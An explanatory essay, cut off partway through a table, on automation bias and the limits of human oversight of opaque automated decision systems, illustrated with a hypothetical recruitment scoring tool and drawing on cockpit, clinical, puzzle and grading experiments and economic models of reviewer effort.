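# Automation bias and managers' oversight of opaque decision systems

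## What automation bias is, and who oversees an automated decision

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough regard to evidence against it. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying aircraft cockpits, where computers had begun to plan routes and diagnose faults for the crew. Researchers have since found it in medical diagnosis and in other work where a person decides with a computer's advice. It matters because many organisations rely on a person to catch a machine's mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard on which every legal regime relies. That safeguard provides little protection if the overseer nearly always agrees with the system, including when the system is wrong.

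### Automation bias and automation complacency

A commission error means acting on a system's wrong recommendation, as when a driver follows the satnav past a no-entry sign. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when someone sends a letter with "form" instead of "from" because the spell-checker did not underline it.

In both examples the person could have known better, because the sign was at the corner and the letter was on the screen. The definitions depend on such information being available. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on several years of experiments, defines a commission error as following an automated directive without verifying it against other available information, or despite other information that contradicts it. A driver who follows a wrong satnav on an unmarked road with no map does not show automation bias, because the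 driver has nothing to check it against.

Automation complacency, a related problem, is monitoring an automated system too little because people assume it is working. It concerns where people look, whereas automation bias concerns how much weight they give the system's answer. A driver following a satnav is complacent if they never look at the road signs, and shows automation bias if they see a sign that contradicts the satnav but trust the satnav anyway.

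Automation bias and complacency overlap in practice, and researchers disagree on how to separate them. Skitka attributes both kinds of error to automation bias. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues attribute errors to automation bias when the machine gives incorrect advice, and to complacency when people fail to notice that advice is missing. By their definition, the letter-writer's error was complacency, not automation bias. The disagreement is partly about labels, but it means that two studies of "automation bias" can count different errors.

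*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on computer-aided pathology, describes a still narrower measure, which Goddard and colleagues proposed in a 2012 review. It counts only the cases in which a person first reached the right answer alone and then switched to the system's wrong one. This leaves out people who would have been wrong anyway, so the measure is cleaner than a count of every time someone accepted wrong advice. But it requires a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice, which an ordinary workplace is unlikely to have.

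### From control rooms to cockpits

The concern about automation bias is older than the term. Bainbridge (1983) discussed it in *Ironies of Automation*, using examples from process plants and some from flight decks. She argued that designers who think human operators are unreliable try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. One of these tasks is monitoring the automatic system. The operator has to judge whether the system is doing the job well, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than the operator.

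Bainbridge doubted that people could monitor automated equipment effectively. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators also monitor poorly once the equipment has run acceptably for a long time. The classic remedy was to make the operator keep a written log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a recruiter can tick a box to confirm "application reviewed" without paying attention to the application.

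She also remarks that an operator who spots trouble may have instructions to call a supervisor, who will be no help if his own knowledge is out of date. Organisations, she adds, keep people in automated systems for reasons other than efficiency, such as the public's unwillingness to accept a high-risk system with no human in it. So a person may be assigned to check a system for reasons that have little to do with whether anyone in that position can check it.

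Bainbridge argued from the nature of the task, while the cockpit studies of the 1990s tested people. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had professional pilots fly simulated flights that contained opportunities for both kinds of error. They traced such errors to the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, in this case relying on the automated cue instead of carefully looking for and weighing information.

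People also miss things without automation, so Skitka and her group ran an experiment with a comparison group. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and gauges. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this half that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed about 2.4 of those six on average, compared with 0.2 for students without it.

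Over all 100 events, however, the students with the aid did better. Removing it would have prevented one kind of mistake but made overall performance worse, which is why automation bias is hard to deal with. People can also rely too much on a system they underrate. On average, these students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. The experiment tested students using joysticks, so it cannot settle how far the result applies to professionals doing desk work.

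For some years, researchers studied complacency and automation bias largely separately. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed both lines of research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and proposed a single account based on attention. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention and the person neglects the automated one. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias, which had seemed to be a separate fault in decision-making, involves similar processes of attention. The two overlap because in both the person gives too little attention to the raw information, either by not looking at it or by not taking it in.

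Automation bias doesn't seem to be limited to people with competing tasks. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites later work by Lyell and colleagues that also found it in single-task settings, possibly because the output was complicated to verify. This finding is more relevant to office work than the joystick task is, because a person who reviews applications all day has one task, and checking a score properly is hard.

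These findings still apply to newer systems. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites Bainbridge and Skitka to explain why people are bad at overseeing AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define automation bias in much the same words as the cockpit researchers and note that evidence of it has accumulated for work with generative AI. They add that its strength and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome.

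### Three sources of opacity

A hypothetical company receives 10,000 job applications a month and has bought a scoring system from a vendor. The system scores each application and recommends inviting or rejecting the applicant. A recruiter sees the application next to the score and can overrule any result. The head of recruitment is accountable for the process, with a board above her. The company, which uses the system, is called the deployer, and the vendor, which built it, is called the provider.

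A system is opaque when its users cannot inspect or follow the reasons for its results. For this company, the opacity can come from the vendor's secrecy, the model's complexity or the large number of decisions, and each of these sources calls for a different remedy.

Secrecy is the simplest cause of opacity. The vendor may decline to disclose which past applications it used to build the system or which factors raise the score. Bengio and colleagues report that developers of general-purpose AI also usually limit what they reveal about their training data. Non-disclosure can have legitimate reasons, such as protecting intellectual property, but it can also hide problematic practices. Where secrecy is the only obstacle, someone at the vendor knows the answer, and a contract or a regulator may require the vendor to disclose it.

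Opacity is harder to remove by negotiation when it comes from complexity. For general-purpose AI models, Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numerical settings, called parameters, and the models spread information across them in a way that makes it difficult to tie a behaviour to any one part. Techniques for explaining the models require major simplifying assumptions and can mislead. A hiring tool may not have this problem, since some scoring systems could be little more than a weighted checklist that anyone can work through by hand. But if the vendor has built its product on a large language model, full disclosure would not solve the problem for the buyer, because the vendor cannot trace how the model reaches its outputs either.

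The volume of decisions also makes oversight difficult. Even if the scoring rule were public and short, there would still be 10,000 results a month, and a recruiter who needed six minutes to read an application and form a view would need 1,000 hours to read them all. Bainbridge saw an equivalent problem in control rooms. A computer decides faster than the operator and takes more factors into account, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Her operators had only seconds, whereas a recruiter can stop at any one application and read it with care. But no recruiter can read all of them, and some faults show up only across many cases. For example, if the system marks down people who took a career break, each rejection may look defensible by itself.

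Burrell (2016) divides the subject differently in *How the machine thinks*, an article on systems such as credit scoring and spam filters. She also begins with secrecy, then adds technical illiteracy and an opacity that comes from the characteristics of machine learning and the scale at which it operates. Technical illiteracy is surely common in recruitment departments, but a company can hire someone who reads code. Burrell treats complexity and scale together, but it helps a buyer to separate them, because a simpler model would reduce the complexity without reducing the number of cases waiting for review.

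Opacity also complicates the definition of automation bias. Skitka's commission error requires other information that the person could have checked. Our recruiter usually has the application, and can disagree with a score without knowing how the system produced it. But if the score depends on a comparison with thousands of past employees whose records the recruiter cannot see, the recruiter has little to check it against. A recruiter who accepts such a score may be fully alert, and telling recruiters to concentrate harder would not help.

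### The reviewer, the manager and the leaders

The reviewer, in this case the recruiter, is the person who sees a single result and can accept or overrule it. Nobody higher up knows as much about the individual applicant. The recruiter can notice that the system has overlooked a qualification, or that an odd career history has a good explanation. Checking whether a result is right takes time and effort (the verification cost). The recruiter also sees only the cases that reach one desk, and seldom learns what became of the people the company turned away.

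The authority to overrule a system also gives a person less control than it seems to. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a person can remain responsible for the final decision while the system shifts attention, confidence and responsibility in ways that shape their judgment. For example, a recruiter who sees a score of 31 before opening a file will read it differently.

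The manager is answerable for the process in which reviewers and the system work. The head of recruitment reads few applications. She sees how many came in, how long they waited, and perhaps the override rate, which is the share of all results that reviewers overrule. She has wider powers than a recruiter and can allow more time per case, rearrange the screen, press the vendor for answers or ask for the system to be withdrawn. But she cannot work out the detection rate, the share of wrong results that reviewers overrule, because she would have to know which results were wrong, and the process exists partly because nobody knows that in advance. A low override rate is equally consistent with an excellent system and with recruiters who have stopped checking.

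The leaders are the senior executives and the board. They have the most power over the system but are the furthest from any single result, because they see reports that managers compile from counts like these. They can approve or cancel the purchase, limit what the company automates, pay for independent tests and decide what they want to hear about. They also answer for the company's regulatory exposure, meaning the penalties, claims and orders it risks through what its systems do, whether or not its leaders know about it.

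*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out three common terms for oversight. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, a human "on the loop" monitors and steps in for exceptions, and a human "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. The terms describe what a person does with the decisions, so they don't always match the job titles of recruiter, head of recruitment and board member in that order. A recruiter who accepts results a page at a time and opens only the strange ones is on the loop, even if the company's policy has a human approving every decision.

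*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* observes that most research on over-reliance looks at the person who uses the system. Some work also considers institutions. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites Green (2022), who argues that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms work in practice as rubber stamps. Managers and leaders are probably open to the same errors as reviewers, since a head of recruitment whose dashboard shows no warnings is in much the same position as the letter-writer who sees no underlined words. The cockpit experiments did not test this. Their participants faced individual events and had accurate instruments beside the automated aid, which a board reading a quarterly report does not have.

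## How people come to accept wrong recommendations

People who work with a system that makes recommendations usually check them at first. They check less as the recommendations keep turning out right, and they may eventually accept a wrong one that they would have caught in the first week.

### How checking declines

When a company first installs a scoring system, a conscientious recruiter probably reads every application before she accepts its score. Most scores look right to her, and she also has interviews to arrange and hiring managers to call back, so checking the scores comes to seem the least necessary of her tasks. She begins to skim applications with unsurprising scores and reads in full only those whose scores look odd. Parasuraman and Manzey described this shift of attention, which can happen without her ever deciding to check less.

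A run of correct results is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If a system gets one job application in 100 wrong, a recruiter who checks 100 results perfectly still has a 37% chance of finding no errors, and could then reasonably conclude that the system doesn't need checking. But at 10,000 applications a month, it would produce about 100 wrong results.

When a manager checks less, she also sees less of the evidence that would lead her to check more. Suppose she handles 500 applications a month and the system gets 5% of them, or 25, wrong. If she reads only one application in five and catches every error in those, she finds about five errors, and nobody tells her about the other 20. Going by the errors she noticed, she would think the system was wrong only 1% of the time. That seems to justify reading even fewer applications, so she grows more confident in the decisions while putting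 less work into them.

In recruitment, a company usually discovers only one kind of error. An interviewer will probably notice if the system recommends a weak applicant, but if it rejects a strong one, the applicant finds a job elsewhere and the company never learns of the mistake.

Feedback seems to affect trust, though perhaps not by much. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, each reviewed 21 fictional patient cases with an AI-generated diagnosis and recommendation. Only 10 of the 21 recommendations were right, and the clinicians learned after each decision whether the recommendation had been correct. Their trust fell only slightly over the session, and only in one of the two sets of cases. This was a small pilot study, but its participants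 learned about every error immediately, whereas a recruiter learns about very few.

A more reliable system doesn't necessarily reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. One likely reason is that an aid of varying accuracy keeps making visible errors, which keep people checking its output. Kahn and colleagues take the finding to mean that higher accuracy increases automation bias. But the two kinds of aid differed in consistency as well as average accuracy, so it's hard to say which mattered.

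Even if people check a better system less, the final decisions can improve. Suppose a system is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers let 40% of its errors through. Then 4% of final decisions are wrong because of it. If a better system is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers let 90% of its errors through, the figure is 1.8%. Reviewers give almost no protection to the people affected by the better system's errors, but fewer people are affected.

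People may also accept a wrong recommendation because correcting it takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) describes a randomised experiment, apparently the one in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer errors, but this is only a correlation because the experiment did not assign people's attitudes. The company could create the same imbalance in effort by letting recruiters accept a score with one click but asking for a written reason whenever they overrule one.

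That experiment concerned the effort of correcting an error, but finding the error can be even harder. A recruiter can't look up whether an applicant would do the job well; she has to predict it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that most of the studies reporting automation bias had used prognostic tasks, in which people predict an outcome, and suggests that the difficulty of these tasks can add to the bias. If checking takes a long time and still leaves the recruiter unsure, a clear score is attractive even if she doesn't particularly trust the system.

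### Why agreement proves nothing

A recruiter who nearly always agrees with the system may or may not be checking it, so researchers measure two kinds of error. The over-reliance rate is the probability that a person accepts a recommendation when it is wrong, which equals one minus the detection rate. The under-reliance rate is the probability that a person rejects a recommendation when it is right.

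The agreement rate combines these two rates with the accuracy of the system. If the system is right with probability $p$, and a reviewer has an over-reliance rate $o$ and an under-reliance rate $u$, the reviewer agrees with the system at the rate

$$p(1-u) + (1-p)o$$

When $p$ is close to 1, the second term is tiny whatever the value of $o$, so the agreement rate contains hardly any information about how the reviewer handles wrong results, which is what the company most wants to know.

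Suppose two recruiters each handle 1,000 results, of which 50 are wrong, and each overrules 40. The first reads carefully, and all 40 results she overrules are wrong. The second picks 40 at random to look diligent, and on average overrules two wrong results and 38 right ones. Both agree with the system 96% of the time, but their over-reliance rates, meaning the share of wrong results they accept, are 20% and 96%.

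The agreement rate also changes with the system's accuracy, even if the reviewers' behavior stays the same. The clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones, so they agreed with the system about 66% of the time. If they behaved the same way with a system that was right 95% of the time, they would agree with it about 82% of the time. A manager might read the higher figure as a sign that the reviewers trusted the system more or had improved.

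Choudhury and colleagues also asked the clinicians how much they trusted each recommendation before revealing whether it was correct. On a seven-point scale, the clinicians trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than right ones. They had some sense that something was off, but still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. The true share may be a little higher, because the researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections. Asking reviewers whether they trust a system is therefore a poor substitute for counting what they accept.

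The over-reliance rate can include mistakes that people would have made without the advice. To measure the advice's effect, researchers need to know how accurate people are unaided. They can test the same people without the system or randomly assign the system to only some people. Choudhury and colleagues did neither, so their study can't show how many of the accepted errors the AI caused.

### What happens when the advice is wrong half the time

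Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured unaided accuracy. Their three experiments and a small online replication had 1,372 participants in total. The task was a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the answer that comes quickly to mind is wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

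In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such questions in a laboratory. Shaw and Nave randomly gave about two-thirds of the participants access to a version of ChatGPT, which they could consult or ignore on each question. Hidden instructions made it randomly return either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. These participants opened the chat on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

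The 80% figure probably overstates the assistant's influence. Its wrong answer was the intuitive one, so some participants would have given it anyway. People may also have opened the chat mainly for questions they found hard. Comparison with the group that had no assistant avoids both problems. That group got 46% of the questions right. Participants with an assistant got 71% right when it was set to be correct and 32% when it was set to be wrong, including the questions on which they never consulted it. So wrong advice lowered the share of correct answers by 14 percentage points, or nearly a third.

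The assistant still helped on average. Although it was wrong about half the time, participants who had it got about 51% right overall, compared with 46% for those without it. On these figures, the assistant improves accuracy if it is right more than about 36% of the time, assuming people keep using it in the same way. Skitka's joystick experiment had a similar result.

Confidence rose more than accuracy did. Participants with the assistant rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it, and confidence was not significantly lower among people who had received more wrong answers. This is a problem for any process that relies on reviewers to ask for help when they feel unsure.

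The second experiment tested time pressure by giving about half of its 485 participants 30 seconds per question. The deadline lowered accuracy from 47% to 33% on questions without the assistant, and from 52% to 39% on questions with it. Participants who opened the chat followed wrong answers at about the same rate with the deadline (72%) as without it (75%). But in an analysis that pooled the experiments, people under time pressure overrode the assistant and answered correctly in only 6% of the cases where it was wrong, about 12 points less than without time pressure. In another 14%, about eight points more, they overrode it but still answered incorrectly. A hurried reviewer may still suspect an error but lack the time to work out the right answer.

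About half of the 450 participants in the third experiment could earn 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told after every question whether they had been right. The table compares this experiment with the first. The last column covers only the questions on which participants consulted the assistant.

| Shaw and Nave | Correct, unaided | Correct, assistant right | Correct, assistant wrong | Wrong answers followed |
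|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 79.8% |
| Experiment 3, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 80.0% |
| Experiment 3, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 57.7% |

With rewards and feedback, participants followed far fewer wrong answers. They also followed slightly more of the right ones (92% instead of 88%), so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious of everything. Shaw and Nave gave rewards and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which made the difference.

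The rewards and feedback look less effective when accuracy under wrong advice is compared with unaided accuracy. Wrong advice lowered participants' accuracy by 12 points without the rewards and feedback and by 19 points with them. Participants who received them solved more of the puzzles alone, so they had more right answers to lose. Each participant answered only one question unaided, so the increase could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the harm shrank. An organisation that tracked only how often its reviewers accepted wrong advice would have concluded that the rewards and feedback clearly worked.

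Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI answer "cognitive surrender" and distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates part of a task but keeps thinking. They classify participants who follow a wrong AI answer as surrendering, and those who override it and answer correctly as offloading. This only roughly indicates what participants were thinking, because someone who reasoned carefully but fell for the same tempting answer would also count as surrendering.

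Shaw and Nave's results suggest that automation bias can also arise without a slow decline in checking. Their participants had not seen a long run of correct results, and in the third experiment half of them saw the errors as they happened. A ready answer with a fluent explanation was enough to produce the bias. A new recruiter might therefore accept wrong scores in her first week, before she has any reason to trust the system. But puzzles with small rewards differ greatly from recruitment, and Shaw and Nave point out that they observed a single session, whereas people at work use a system repeatedly and their trust in it changes.

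### Errors among experts

Professionals working on familiar tasks make these errors too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases a wrong AI estimate led the expert to change an assessment that had been correct. The paper cites rates of 6% to 11% from earlier studies in other medical fields.

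This 7% is based on Goddard and colleagues' narrow measure, so it cannot be compared with the 80% and 50% above. A low figure can still matter a lot in a large operation if the cases are consequential and nobody rechecks them.

Pathologists estimating a percentage can also move part of the way towards the advice, which a count of accepted and rejected results would miss. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice. If $I$ is a person's initial estimate, $A$ the advice and $F$ the final estimate, the weight of advice is

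$$\frac{F-I}{A-I}$$

If a recruiter would have given an applicant 60 points but settles on 45 after seeing a system score of 30, she has moved halfway to the system's score, so the weight she gave its advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

*Stuck on Suggestions* used a related statistical model and found that the AI estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the pathologist's own first estimate. The paper treats this as anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. But it also notes that moving about halfway towards advice is generally rational when the advice is well-intentioned and independent of one's own view, and that people typically move only about 30% of the way. So the average weight given to the AI estimate doesn't show by itself that the pathologists relied on it too much. They also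 moved towards estimates that were wrong, which is clearer evidence of a problem.

Half of the images in each round had a time limit. As in Shaw and Nave's experiment, time pressure did not make the experts accept wrong advice more often. However, they relied more on the AI's number, and when they were wrong, their answers were further from the correct one. Experts with more professional experience, and those who had been more confident when working alone, relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more.

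An older experiment on mammograms supports the same conclusion. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists simulated AI advice, some of it deliberately wrong. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that the radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the advice was incorrect. Sánchez treats such evidence as a signal rather than proof because it comes from single or limited studies, some of them simulations.

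The same review describes a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in the Swedish breast-screening programme. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, and cut the reading workload by 44%. This is compatible with the simulation's findings, because the simulation tested what radiologists do when the advice is wrong, whereas the trial measured the result of using a real system that was presumably right most of the time.

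### People who reject good advice

People can also err by rejecting a system's recommendations in favour of their own judgment, even with evidence that the system is more reliable. This tendency is called algorithm aversion. Shaw and Nave cite Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), who found that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake, but also Logg and colleagues (2019), who found that people frequently prefer an algorithm's judgment to a human's on structured tasks. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

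Doctors sometimes gain little from good advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. The physicians may have distrusted its answers or asked it the wrong questions.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent when the two overlapped, which is a little like counting two newspaper stories as separate confirmation when both came from the same press release. This second mistake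 would tend to make radiologists too sure of a conclusion whenever the AI agrees, even if they generally give its predictions too little weight.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries, who were of similar age and had also attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an adversary. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still being tested, and could keep or change their answer.

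The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. They were nearly twice as likely to switch when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing, but this description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education and experience of AI may be the reason.

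A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that the public were worse at the task. In the practice rounds, before any advice, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, when guessing between the two possible answers would give about 50%. Many members of the public were therefore changing an answer that was little better than a guess, which isn't obviously a mistake even when the advice turns out to be wrong. The cadets had better reasons to keep their first answer. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of training, because the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were volunteers.

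A grading experiment shows that the same people can treat a system differently depending on whether it errs too high or too low. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review student work already marked 5 out of 10. Some teachers received work that deserved 8, and others received work that deserved 2. The researchers told some that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system. Each teacher saw a list showing which of the five answers were right, so they could work out the fair mark.

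When the mark of 5 was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from an AI ended up 0.3 points (22%) further from the fair mark than those who believed it came from a colleague, whose average gap was about 1.4 points. When the 5 was too generous, its supposed source made no significant difference. So the teachers were more willing to let an AI's mark stand than a colleague's when it was too low, but they did not trust AI more or less in general.

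The label mattered less than the mark already on the page. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been three points from the fair mark. On average, teachers ended up between 1.4 and 1.9 points away, whatever the label and direction of the error, even though they had a list of the correct answers. Some may have had their own ideas about a fair mark. Still, any number already on the page seems to influence people's judgement, and the AI label seems to increase that influence slightly in some cases.

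Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers read harshness as a sign of competence, but the evidence is thin. They asked teachers about the grader's ability only after the teachers had given their mark, and in both versions teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI. The asymmetry still matters to anyone who uses scores to reject people. If recruiters behave like these teachers, they will be slowest to correct unfairly low scores, which are also the errors the company never hears about.

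### Why reliance differs between settings

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* compared experiments in which people worked with AI recommendations. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who benefit financially from finishing quickly, on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. The survey concludes that much of the over-reliance in earlier studies may have come from participants with no incentive to check.

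That can't be the full explanation, because the pathologists were experts on a familiar task and still abandoned correct answers. But it is a good reason not to apply the 80% from Shaw and Nave's puzzles to a recruitment department. It also suggests that the recruiters most like those online workers, with a quota to meet and no stake in the outcome, are most likely to accept wrong recommendations. A busy reviewer may also have good practical reasons not to check every result.

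A person's confidence in their own ability seems to matter as much as their opinion of the system. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites Lee and Moray (1992), who found that people tend to go along with automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. This would explain why someone with little confidence on an unfamiliar puzzle accepts a fluent but wrong answer, and why a radiologist made confident by years of practice gives a useful prediction too little weight. Both can make these mistakes even with a reasonable view of the AI, because they can misjudge their own skill.

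Actual skill helps differently, because a skilled person can recognise a wrong answer. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants who scored higher on a short reasoning test were much less likely to follow wrong advice, and those who trusted AI more were much more likely to. The cadets' better results in practice fit this pattern. Confidence without skill would lead people to override advice more often, but not necessarily more accurately.

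General knowledge of AI protects people less dependably. The cadets knew more about AI than the public and switched less. But in the grading experiment, the teachers who reported the most confidence with technology were among those who deferred most to the harsh AI mark, although the differences between groups were uncertain. Sánchez also describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by wrong advice. Knowing how AI fails in general probably doesn't help people much in recognizing that a particular score is wrong.

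People are also more likely to accept an error that seems plausible. Shaw and Nave's assistant gave wrong answers that already felt right, and the harsh mark may have looked like the work of a strict examiner. Almost any recruiter would notice if the scoring system recommended someone with no relevant experience for a senior engineering job. A recruiter would much more easily accept an error that matches what they already half believe, such as a low score for an applicant with gaps in their employment.

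The same recruiter could therefore overrule good scores for the jobs she knows best, because she is sure of her own judgment, and accept bad scores for technical jobs she doesn't understand. Her override rate could still look normal.

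## Why careful checking may not pay for the reviewer

A reviewer who judges the system accurately can still accept wrong results, because checking takes her own time and the errors mostly harm other people. If a recruiter spends six minutes reading an application properly, she has six minutes less for the interviews and phone calls that her manager counts. If she skips the reading and the system has wrongly rejected someone, the applicant loses a chance at a job and the company loses a good employee, but the recruiter probably never hears about it.

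*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same problem among people who review software changes proposed by AI. When the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, shallow review becomes rational, even for someone who intends to be careful. Economists have modeled such situations without assuming any psychological bias. Their models show when incentives alone lead to poor checking and when a reviewer is right not to check.

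### Biased and rational deference

A reviewer defers to a system when she accepts its result instead of working out her own. Her deference is biased if she gives the result more weight than the evidence supports, for example because she thinks the system is more accurate than it is. It is rational if she judges the system's accuracy correctly and accepts the result because checking would take more time and effort than the expected benefit justifies.

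*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) sets out a model of rational deference. The reviewer is right with probability $P_H$ if she works out the answer herself, and the system is right with probability $P_{AI}$. Working it out costs her effort worth $\lambda$. If being right instead of wrong is worth $v$ to her, she does best to accept the system's answer whenever

$$P_H - P_{AI} \le \frac{\lambda}{v}$$

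A reviewer may therefore accept the system's recommendation even when she would be more accurate alone. Suppose a recruiter would be right about 90% of applications, the system is right about 85%, and she values the effort of reading an application at $4. If a wrong decision costs her the equivalent of only $10, in lost bonus or embarrassment, reading the application gains her 50 cents on average, which is less than the effort is worth to her, so it makes sense for her to skip it. If the same wrong decision costs the company $1,000, her reading gains the company $50 on average, so the company has good reason to want her to do it.

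An override rate doesn't distinguish biased deference from rational deference, but the two respond to different changes. A recruiter who overrates the system should check more once she learns its true error rate. One who already knows the error rate has no such reason to change, but she would check more if checking were quicker or if she had more to lose. Shaw and Nave's participants followed fewer wrong answers when they received rewards and feedback. The feedback may have corrected their beliefs while the rewards raised their stakes, so it is unclear how much of their original deference was rational.

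The distinction also reveals a gap in the definition of automation bias, which doesn't specify whose purposes determine what counts as "enough regard" for contrary evidence. The recruiter in the example gives it enough regard for her own purposes but too little for the company's.

### Why a better system can reduce effort

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) ask whether an employer should give the final decision to a worker or to an AI system. They assume that the worker has to make an effort to find out which option is best, and that the employer can't order her to do so.

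The employer and the worker have several options, such as different applicants to invite. The employer's favourite is worth $B$ to the employer and $\beta b$ to the worker. The worker's favourite is worth $b$ to her and $\alpha B$ to the employer. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lie between 0 and 1, and values near 1 mean that the two sides want nearly the same thing. Some other options are so bad that both sides would rather do nothing, which is worth zero, than choose blindly.

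The system identifies the employer's favourite with probability $E$, which measures its capability. The worker learns what the options are worth with probability $e$, and a higher $e$ requires more effort, $g(e)$. She must choose her effort before she knows whether the system will identify the favourite.

If the system has the final say, the employer follows it whenever it finds an answer and otherwise relies on the worker. The employer's payoff $u_P$ and the worker's payoff $u_H$ are then

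$$u_P = EB + (1-E)e\alpha B$$

$$u_H = E\beta b + (1-E)eb - g(e)$$

The worker's effort makes a difference only when the system fails, which happens with probability $1-E$. She therefore increases her effort until its marginal disutility, $g'(e)$, equals $(1-E)b$. When $E$ rises, her effort is less likely to matter, so she exerts less.

If the worker has the final say, she chooses her own favourite whenever she finds it, and takes the system's answer if she doesn't:

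$$u_P = e\alpha B + (1-e)EB$$

$$u_H = eb + (1-e)E\beta b - g(e)$$

The reviewer's effort now satisfies $g'(e) = (1-\beta E)b$. She works at least as hard as before, because her findings always count. But she can still fall back on the system's answer, and the better that answer is, the less reason she has to look for herself.

To see the size of the effect, let $B = b = 1$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and the cost of effort be $e^2/2$. The worker's effort is then $1-E$ when the system decides and $1-\beta E$ when she does. The table uses $\beta = 0.5$ for the second case.

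| System's capability $E$ | Effort, system decides | Employer's payoff, system decides | Effort, worker decides | Employer's payoff, worker decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no system) | 1.00 | 0.900 | 1.00 | 0.900 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.776 | 0.90 | 0.830 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.724 | 0.80 | 0.800 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.744 | 0.70 | 0.810 |
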